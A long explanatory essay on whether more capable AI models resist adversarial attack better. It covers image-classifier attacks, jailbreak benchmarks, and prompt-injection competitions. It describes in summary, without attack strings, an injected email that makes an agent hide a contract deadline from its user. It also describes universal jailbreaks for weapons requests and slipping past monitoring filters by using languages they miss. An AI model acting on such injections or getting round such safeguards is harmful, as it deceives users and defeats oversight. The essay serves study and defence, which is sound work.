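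Even a large lag would not show that *all* the gains came from something other than tracking. In the earlier example, errors under attack fell from 70 to 60 in 100, so tracking may have improved somewhat. Mitchell's grid puzzles give more direct evidence, because her group asked the models to state the rule they had used. When people got a grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90 percent of the time. The models did so about 70 percent of the time, and the rules they stated nearly always matched the grids they had produced. A stated rule is only a rough guide to how a model reached its answer, but these 2025 models seem to have got most of their correct answers from the intended rule and a sizeable minority from something else.

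## The view that worst-case failures measure something else

Other researchers accept that attacks fool AI systems, and can accept that the weakness lasts as the systems improve, but deny that this shows much about whether the systems understand. They think that, among the hundred imaginary systems, those with understanding would often show a robustness lag too, so the lag is only weak evidence that a system lacks understanding. They need not believe that any current system understands. Their case draws on psychology, experiments with image classifiers, and a philosophical puzzle about fragile glasses.

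### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show it, a distinction that comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants apparently expect objects to fall, even though they drop their toys. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones. They may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should judge machines with the same care.

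Firestone wants comparisons that allow for the different limits of people and machines. A classifier receives exact pixel values, whereas people see a screen through eyes that blur the picture, and some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues therefore designed attacks that had to fool classifiers even after the images had passed through a model of the human retina. The successful attacks added features that people could see, and people who got only a brief look at an altered picture of a cat called it a dog.

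Firestone also discusses abstract patterns that classifiers confidently label "crossword puzzle". A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer "grey bars on a swirling background". Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar list, with alternatives such as "bagel" and "starfish", and the participants' choices matched the classifier's more often than chance.

The rules of the test explain the classifier's odd answer in the crossword case. That explanation does not apply to the panda image labelled a gibbon, because "panda" was on the list and the classifier had just used it for the unaltered image. The retina experiment helps explain why faint noise does not fool people, but not why the noise outweighs the ears and eye patches that the classifier can also detect. Firestone also sets aside whether machines are truly intelligent and asks only whether they process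 things as people do, so using his distinction to defend machine understanding takes it further than he does.

Still, the distinction shows how a lag could arise in a system that does understand. Suppose a student gets better at maths every year but always freezes at the blackboard. Her written marks rise, her blackboard marks hardly move, and the gap between them grows along with her understanding. A fixed obstacle could produce the same growing gap in successive AI models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up Firestone's distinction and cites Hu and Frank, who showed that extra demands in a task can hide a model's abilities. But anyone defending this view has to say what the obstacle is.

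### Patterns that people cannot see

Springer and colleagues took their method of relabelling altered photographs from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The original experiment tested whether the patterns attackers exploit also help classify ordinary pictures.

Let a feature $g(x)$ be any measurement of an image, such as how furry it looks, and let the right label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if it points to the right label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change:

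$$E\,[\,y\, g(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad E\,\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} y\, g(x')\Big] > 0$$

If the first average is 0.3 and an attacker can always push the feature 0.5 in the wrong direction, the second average is −0.2. Such a feature helps the classifier on ordinary images but misleads it under attack, and Ilyas and colleagues call it non-robust.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each picture a random false label, then altered the picture so that an existing classifier assigned it that label. A new classifier trained only on these altered pictures and their false labels got 63.3 percent of ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

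In a harder version, the false labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog picture had the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on the visible subject would get every ordinary test picture wrong, but the one trained on these labels got 43.7 percent right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0 percent on the first and 33.4 percent on the harder one. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical pictures.

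Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are real properties of the photographs, which people dismiss only because they cannot see them. Ears or a tail are no more useful to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. If that is right, the noise on the panda changed genuine evidence about the label, and the critics' assumption that attacks leave the important features alone is true only of the features that matter to people.

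In a published comment on the experiment, Eric Wallace objected that the false labels came from a classifier that had learned from correct ones, so its knowledge could have leaked into the new classifier. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that only knowledge of non-robust features could have leaked. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as natural ones. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), that work shows they are shortcuts that help only when a network learns from labelled examples. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered photographs on which standard classifiers do worse than robust ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. Patterns that help on average can thus mislead a classifier even without an attack.

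The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests that some of the patterns may be artefacts rather than noise or real properties of the photographs. Artefacts are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, when a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch, although the horn itself has not changed. Weather forecasters use similar shifts to estimate speed, but the drop in pitch misleads anyone who does not know what causes it. A classifier fooled by noise might similarly be responding to something informative but misreading it.

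Buckner allows that other patterns may be real, like the colours that many animals see and most people cannot. To tell real patterns from artefacts, he proposes analysing the same data with very different methods, because a pattern that appears in all the analyses is more likely to be real. Features that help under only one kind of training look suspicious by that test.

Crawford and colleagues ran a narrower test of this kind, training four copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. An attack that exploits a pattern in the photographs should also affect the copies, while one that exploits a flaw specific to one network should not. When the attacker could change pixel values by up to 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 40 percent of successful attacks barely affected the copies. That share was only 0.2 percent at the usual limit of 8.

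But attacks can carry over between networks for another reason. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions to store them in, so the features overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If a hundred unrelated features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "gibbon", although nothing in the picture looks like a gibbon.

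Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that this is enough to make small artificial networks vulnerable. As different networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5 to 98 percent. Because networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, an attack can fool all four copies without using any pattern in the photographs.

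In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training reduces the overlap in small networks and, by an indirect measure, in a real image classifier. They could not change the overlap directly in the real classifier, so they do not know how much of its weakness the overlap explains. They also explain the mislabelled photographs differently. They suggest that the added noise contains mixtures of ordinary useful features that a new network can learn from.

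If interference explains many of these failures, it could be the obstacle that Firestone's distinction requires. A network could have good features for pandas and gibbons, but crowding could distort how they are read. The appeal to invisible patterns applies to fewer failures. Anyone can read the remark about sleeping cats that changed DeepSeek V3's answer to a coin problem, so a pattern hidden from people is unlikely to explain that error.

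### Blocked abilities and missing ones

Perhaps a classifier has the ability to recognise pandas, and adversarial noise merely masks it. Philosophers say a disposition is masked when something stops it from showing without removing it. For example, a glass packed in foam does not break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that a thing can seemingly have a disposition without ever showing it.

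The comparison is imperfect because foam would protect any glass, whereas the noise works only because of how a particular network processes it. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield develops Sungho Choi's suggestion that some kinds of interference with a disposition cannot come from inside the object. If that also applies to masks, a network whose own workings turn noise into a wrong answer lacks the ability to recognise pandas under noise. Other philosophers accept that masks can be internal, and the student who freezes at the blackboard seems to be an example.

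One can test whether a packed glass is fragile by unpacking it and striking it. Similarly, one can test whether an attack merely blocks a classifier's ability by removing the obstacle, without teaching the classifier anything, and checking whether the right answer returns. Crawford and colleagues came close to doing this when they slightly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured attacked pictures. For attacks designed to fool one network but not its copies, the original label returned in about 86 percent of cases. Cropping a picture adds no information about what is in it, so these attacks seem to have blocked an ability the network still had. For ordinary attacks, the label returned in only 4.5 percent of cases. That result gives no such sign of a blocked ability, although a different obstacle might have remained.

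Whether a recovered score is evidence of an ability depends on what the experimenter restores. BERT's scores would also have recovered if someone had restored the telltale words to its test, but those words had provided a shortcut, so removing them had not blocked an ability. Improvement after retraining is ambiguous too. Firestone discusses classifiers that labelled a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues retrained such classifiers on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object, and the classifiers began to use shape instead. Firestone infers that they had already been able to use shape but had never needed to. The retraining may equally have taught them to use it.

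Even a clear case of a blocked ability might not count as understanding. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, holds that understanding a language requires reliable behaviour. If the behaviour must be reliable under attack, a system with a blocked ability does not understand, but it still might if the behaviour only has to be reliable in ordinary conversation.

### Whether the defences excuse too much

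Critics can object that these ideas would keep any error from counting against understanding. A defender can call whatever a system gets wrong a slip in performance, a response to an invisible pattern or a blocked ability.

The reply is that each defence leads to predictions, and some of those predictions have failed. On Firestone's approach, a difference between people and machines that is due to an unfair test should shrink once the test is fair. He describes a case where he thinks the test was already fair. In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine scored at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain the difference. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked the ability,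 much as the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky failed to master sign language even though signing doesn't require a human voice.

If attacks work by adding useful patterns that people cannot see, a new network should be able to learn something useful from attacked pictures. Crawford and colleagues tested this for attacks built to leave the copies unaffected, using a method devised by Preetum Nakkiran. The new networks scored 11.3 and 7.8 percent on ordinary photographs, about the same as guessing, so useful patterns cannot explain why those attacks worked.

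The idea of a blocked ability is the easiest to abuse, because it yields no predictions until someone names the obstacle. A defender who names it in advance could be proved wrong, since the model may still fail once the obstacle is removed. The objection is therefore fair against anyone who only explains failures afterwards. Even if removing the obstacle restores the right answer, that only removes a piece of evidence against understanding, without adding any in favour.

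### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement between the three positions turns on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Does robustness really lag behind capability? The strong version of the capability view predicts no lasting lag, and critics who argue from the trend need one. People who think attacks measure something else can accept either result.
2. Does the progress of attackers explain the lag? Newer models often face newer attacks. If a model's successor is twice as hard to fool but the attackers are twice as good, measured robustness stays flat although the model has improved. A lag that disappears when the attack stays the same tells us about attackers, and the critics could not use it.
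3. Would rare errors alone produce a lag? An attacker needs to find only one mistake. If that is enough to produce a lag in any imperfect system, including one that understands, the lag is weak evidence.
4. Do attacked models still have the relevant knowledge? If researchers can recover the right answer from a model that has just given a wrong one, the attack probably blocked an ability. If they search well and find no trace of it, even on an easy case like the panda, the critics' explanation becomes more likely.

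## Do more capable language models resist attack better?

If robustness lags behind capability, the lag should be visible in released models. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly tested this by ranking models by capability, attacking each one, and checking whether the more capable models resist better. Their results seem to conflict because the studies attacked different things and measured success differently.

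### Old traps and jailbreaks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked which safety benchmarks merely measure capability under another name. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' average was 0 and their spread was 1. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, the model's capability score is

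$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, gives the weights $w_j$ (whose squares add up to 1) that spread the models' scores as widely as possible. A single score works fairly well here because models that are good at maths tend to be good at medicine too, and it captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the benchmark results. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

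Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety test, with safer models ranked higher, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
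| AdvGLUE | Standard language questions, altered to fool earlier models | 65.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote | −42.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks from an automated search over strings of text | −28.4% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so ANLI and AdvGLUE were much like two more capability benchmarks. More capable models tended to do slightly worse on the jailbreaks.

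Image classifiers showed the same split. Ren and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This accuracy had a correlation of 97.9 percent with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of natural photographs that an older classifier had got wrong, but −41.8 percent with resistance to PGD, a search for the most damaging small pixel changes. All the classifiers in their adversarial robustness tests had gone through adversarial training.

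Scores on ANLI and AdvGLUE probably rise with capability because each question has a right answer that a better reasoner is more likely to find. Their traps were also designed for models that are long obsolete and were never adjusted for newer ones, so the benchmarks test performance on hard data rather than resistance to attack. In a jailbreak test, a model passes by not giving the harmful answer. A weak model may pass because it cannot follow an elaborate prompt or produce the harmful material, and a stronger one may fail because it can.

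Ren and colleagues' data cannot show that capability helps against static tests but not against adaptive attacks, because the jailbreak sets were fixed too and every model faced the same prompts. The models had also received very different amounts of safety training, which can easily outweigh the effect of capability. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) shows how much models of similar size can differ. Jailbreaks succeeded 62.0 percent of the time against Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and 18.4 percent against Meta's Llama-3.1, which is only slightly larger. They succeeded 30.8 percent of the time against a Llama model less than half Mistral's size. If the more capable models in a sample come from companies that did less safety training, capability will appear to make models easier to jailbreak.

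### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked the models of most leading AI companies, with their cooperation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there, Davies says some people used to expect that smarter models "would just sort of understand the situation well enough" to withhold harmful information. He has seen no evidence that greater intelligence is the main reason models have become better at resisting attack.

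Part of his evidence comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. Agents are models that can act through tools such as email or payment systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers kept 4,700 effective attacks and replayed them against 19 models. They compared the attacks' success rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

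UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives an R² of 0.097 between GPQA scores and robustness, so a straight line relating the two accounts for less than 10 percent of the differences in robustness between models. The correlation is the square root, about 0.31, and Davies confirms that it is positive, with more capable models "a bit better". UK AISI calls the correlation minimal, while *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, describing the same data, first calls it non-negligible and then argues that individual models do not support it. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack, and o3-mini and o4-mini differed considerably in robustness despite similar capabilities.

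AISI's experts found much larger differences when they timed their own attacks. They were looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. They needed 10 minutes and an already public attack to break one leading system. Another system, released six months later, took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. They still succeeded, as they have with every system they have tested.

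UK AISI attributes most of the variation in robustness to the effort and money that companies put into defence. It doesn't report what each company spent, so this is a judgement by people who worked with the defenders, not a measurement. But one comparison from Davies is hard to explain any other way. His team took about 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological requests that its developer had set out to block, and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the thirtyfold difference.

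Some of that effort goes into training the model to refuse, and some into separate programs that monitor the conversation and block dangerous material. AISI's timings therefore cover the whole product, which can become more robust even if the model understands no more than before. Greater capability can even make a product easier to attack, because an attacker may be able to get past the monitoring program by using a language or code that the model understands and the program does not.

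### The 2026 prompt injection competition

A competition measures the models' own resistance better when the separate filters are turned off. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of one such competition. Gray Swan hosted it, with partners including AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, and the organisers asked companies to turn off any filters that normally protect their models.

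The 464 participants attacked agents through the material the agents read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A message in the inbox contains the attacker's text, meant to make the assistant mark an important contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its reply to the user. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not choose targets by reputation.

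Of about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3 percent. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 200 tries on average to break Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 to break Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The results look much worse when counted by scenario. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If each scenario is one input, robust accuracy was 65 percent for Opus and zero for Gemini. The Opus figure is an upper bound, because successful attacks kept arriving at a steady rate and more attempts would probably have broken more scenarios. However, the participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation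 before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

Dziemian and colleagues also used GPQA to measure capability. GPQA scores had a correlation of −0.31 with the attack success rate, so more capable models were somewhat harder to break. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if capability and robustness were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still produce a correlation at least this strong about 30 percent of the time. Attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2, even though both models scored about 85 percent on GPQA. The researchers conclude that a model's family and the way its developer trained it matter more than raw capability.

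Within the Claude family, robustness rose with capability. The attack success rate was 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Comparing models within one family is more informative than comparing them across companies, since a single developer probably trains its models in similar ways. But three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and a company may work hardest on protecting its flagship model. Amazon's models provide some support for the pattern, since Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and harder to break than Nova 1 Premier.

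The team later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models and added a newer one, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because some of the attacks were chosen because they had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That bias cannot explain the whole difference, though. The team took at most nine attacks per model from each scenario, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, the other attacks must have succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro about 36 percent of the time.

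The replays also suggest that robustness to prompt injection is a fairly general property of a model, rather than a result of which weaknesses attackers happened to find. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. The models can therefore be ranked by robustness, but GPQA scores predict that ranking poorly.

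### How much thirteen models can show

A p-value of 0.3 is easily mistaken for a finding that capability and robustness are unrelated. Thirteen models are far too few to show that. To see what the data do allow, turn the sign around, so that the correlation between capability and robustness is $r = 0.31$. The usual method first converts $r$ to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal:

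$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.31}{0.69} \approx 0.32$$

On that scale the standard error depends only on the number of models, $n$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

The 95 percent interval for $z$ is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.30 to 0.94. Converting back gives a correlation interval of about −0.29 to 0.74.

At the top of that range, capability would account for more than half of the variation in robustness, while at the bottom, more capable models would be somewhat easier to break. The competition found no clear correlation, but this doesn't show that none exists. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.31 from zero at the usual standard would take about 41 models. Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent and several of the thirteen come from the same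 companies.

Earlier results are similarly uncertain. If AISI's R² covers all 19 models from the 2025 replays, the interval for the correlation is about −0.17 to 0.67. For Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models, the same formula is only approximate because they correlated ranks. The intervals are −0.63 to 0.08 for the human jailbreaks, −0.60 to 0.12 for GCG and −0.70 to −0.05 for TAP, so only TAP's excludes zero. The intervals for the 2024 results and the competitions overlap, although the results seem to point in opposite directions.

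Comparing otherwise similar models is one way to avoid the problem of unequal safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Mixtures that produced higher benchmark scores tended to produce less vulnerable models, with a correlation of −0.41 between score and vulnerability. By the formula above, the correlation between capability and robustness is between 0.02 and 0.69. This is some of the best evidence that capability itself helps a little, although the models were small and the jailbreak prompts were fixed.

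### The models of late 2026

Newer figures cover much more capable models, but each set measures something slightly different. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's tests, gives the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra had rates of 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological ones. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had slightly higher rates, 2.3 and 3.3 percent, which fits the pattern in the Claude family. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

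Gray Swan also held a new public competition in November, with 24 models. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range in the earlier competition was narrower, at 0.5 to 8.5 percent, although models were far more capable by the time of the later one. This doesn't show that robustness failed to improve, because the two competitions set different tasks and the later participants could use every attack discovered since the first. The tracker's front page also doesn't specify whether the companies' filters were on, so the figures could describe either the models alone or the products with their filters.

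FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tests AI products along with their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts as safeguards a model's training to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and 500 assembled by experts, on four flagship models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

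Random combinations yielded 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the experts' combinations yielded 385 and 231. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about \$58 for Grok and \$278 for Gemini. For the other two, they estimate a cost of more than \$14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. A thousand failures cannot rule one out, because even if 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, a test of this size would miss them all about 5 percent of the time.

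Capability does not easily explain these differences. The security company F5 Labs (2026) found in July that recent flagship models scored between about 38 and 53 percent on its measure of performance, while its security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3.

Timm and colleagues also deliberately left adaptive attacks out of the leaderboard, so it tested only static ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports on automated attacks against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that only disguised the request almost always failed. Attacks that adapted over many rounds still broke all three models, including Fable 5, for which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak. A clean record on the leaderboard therefore gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and its actual robustness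 may be much lower.

The newest of these measures is the safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December. It mixes the two kinds of test. Artificial Analysis reaches closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever protections the developers have attached. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. The company reasons that a motivated attacker would have the same choices. That makes sense for judging risk, but some of the difference between closed and open models may come from the classifiers rather than from what the models understand.

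The index also measures more than robustness. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. Four of its five parts are public test sets, and the fifth tests whether a model still refuses when common adversarial techniques are used. A model could therefore rise in the index by refusing fewer harmless requests, even if its worst-case performance didn't change.

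### Whether "lag" is the right word

Robustness lags behind capability if it improves more slowly, and a correlation between the two does not measure their rates of improvement. If five models had average-case accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent and robust accuracies of 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 percent, the correlation would be perfect even though robustness had barely improved. If several companies each improved robustness as fast as capability but started from very different levels, the correlation across all their models could be close to zero even though no company's models showed a lag. The weak correlations in the two Gray Swan competitions therefore do not establish that robustness is falling behind, and a strong correlation would not have ruled it out.

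Showing that robustness lags behind capability also requires measuring both on the same task. GPQA measures knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, while the competitions measured whether an agent obeys a stranger's instructions in an email. A better comparison would be how often the same agent handles the same inbox correctly when nobody has tampered with it. Without that figure, one cannot calculate a robustness gap for these models or tell whether it is growing.

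Comparisons of successive systems come closer to measuring a trend, and their results are mixed. AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one system as to break another released six months earlier. AISI estimated that, over roughly the same period, the length of the cyber tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months. The two measures use different units, but it would be odd to conclude from them that robustness was falling behind capability. Experts found universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows no sign of progress. FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attacks on it succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time, and that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

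A released model's robustness depends mainly on who built it and which dangers the builder chose to defend against. Capability probably adds a modest amount. It is therefore more accurate to say that the two are loosely connected than that robustness "lags" capability, which suggests that robustness will eventually reach capability's current level. The gap is still large, since determined attackers keep breaking models that do very well on ordinary tests.

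This weak connection is some evidence against the strong version of the capability view, but it does not refute it, because the intervals include a fairly strong effect of capability. The trend does not give critics a firm argument either, because one can rarely tell whether a weakness in released models persisted because of how the models work or because their developer did little to fix it. Experiments that vary a model's size and keep its training the same can separate these two explanations.

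## Image classifiers and Go programs

Developers train an image classifier to name what a picture shows and a Go program to win games, and a successful attack makes the system fail at that task. A weak refusal policy cannot explain these failures, as it might when a chatbot fully understands a forbidden request but answers it anyway.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Most research on robust classifiers assumes a white-box attacker and a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far each pixel value may change. If $x_i$ is one of the numbers that record the red, green and blue at each point of a picture $x$, the permitted versions of the picture are

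$$S(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

The usual limit is 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a limit of 8 allows up to 17 values for each, so nobody can test every version. Researchers run AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks, and count a picture as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all four. *RobustBench* ranks classifiers by the share of pictures that pass this test, and its organisers also invite attacks tailored to particular classifiers.

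### What more computing power bought

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 percent in 2018 to 71 percent in 2023. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much further computing power could push it. They gave 320 classifiers adversarial training, varying the size of the network, the length of training and the strength of the attacks it used. Some classifiers also learned from a million artificial pictures. The team took the best result at each level of computing power and fitted a curve, where $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training:

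$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto F^{\,0.01}$$

On this trend, ten times as much computing power multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.02. A classifier at 60 percent would reach 61.4 percent, though the exponent is rounded, so the gain could be from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Ordinary training gains much more from extra computing power.

The trend may be too pessimistic. Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce the result of one of the best published recipes, getting 59.9 percent where its inventors got 63.6 percent. They also found that computing power helped considerably more when classifiers trained on the artificial pictures, so a shortage of data may have limited the others.

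Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the data as well. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures of differing quality. For pictures of a given quality, they modelled the training penalty, which combines errors on ordinary and attacked pictures, as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

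Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but $E$ stays the same. The team used the fitted curves to find a more efficient recipe and set a new record of 73.7 percent. The curves also implied that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record, so the 90 percent figure is a very long extrapolation.

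To check how well people could do, three members of the team then looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled the record-holding classifier. On average they named 64 percent correctly. Assuming they would have got all the other test pictures right, their overall score would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged that the original label no longer fitted 727 of the pictures. In some of these the object had become unrecognisable, while in others the alteration had produced a clear picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier.

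Benchmarks are scored on the assumption that such small changes never alter what a picture shows. That assumption was false for about 7 percent of this test set, so some of the classifier's "errors" were reasonable answers. Without those 727 pictures, the classifier still scores only 79.5 percent, compared with about 96.5 percent for people. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the attacks targeted the classifier.

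### Records since 2024

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench, the newest from 2024, with the best ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust classifier in each main category.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
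| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Some published ImageNet results are higher. A very large increase in scale brought a large gain in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, where Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network of a billion parameters on about a billion pictures. It reached 71.0 percent, more than 11 points above the previous record. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.5 percent using artificial pictures in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. Some artificial pictures may resemble the test pictures so closely that they inflate the results, a possibility that Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate in *Rethinking RobustBench*.

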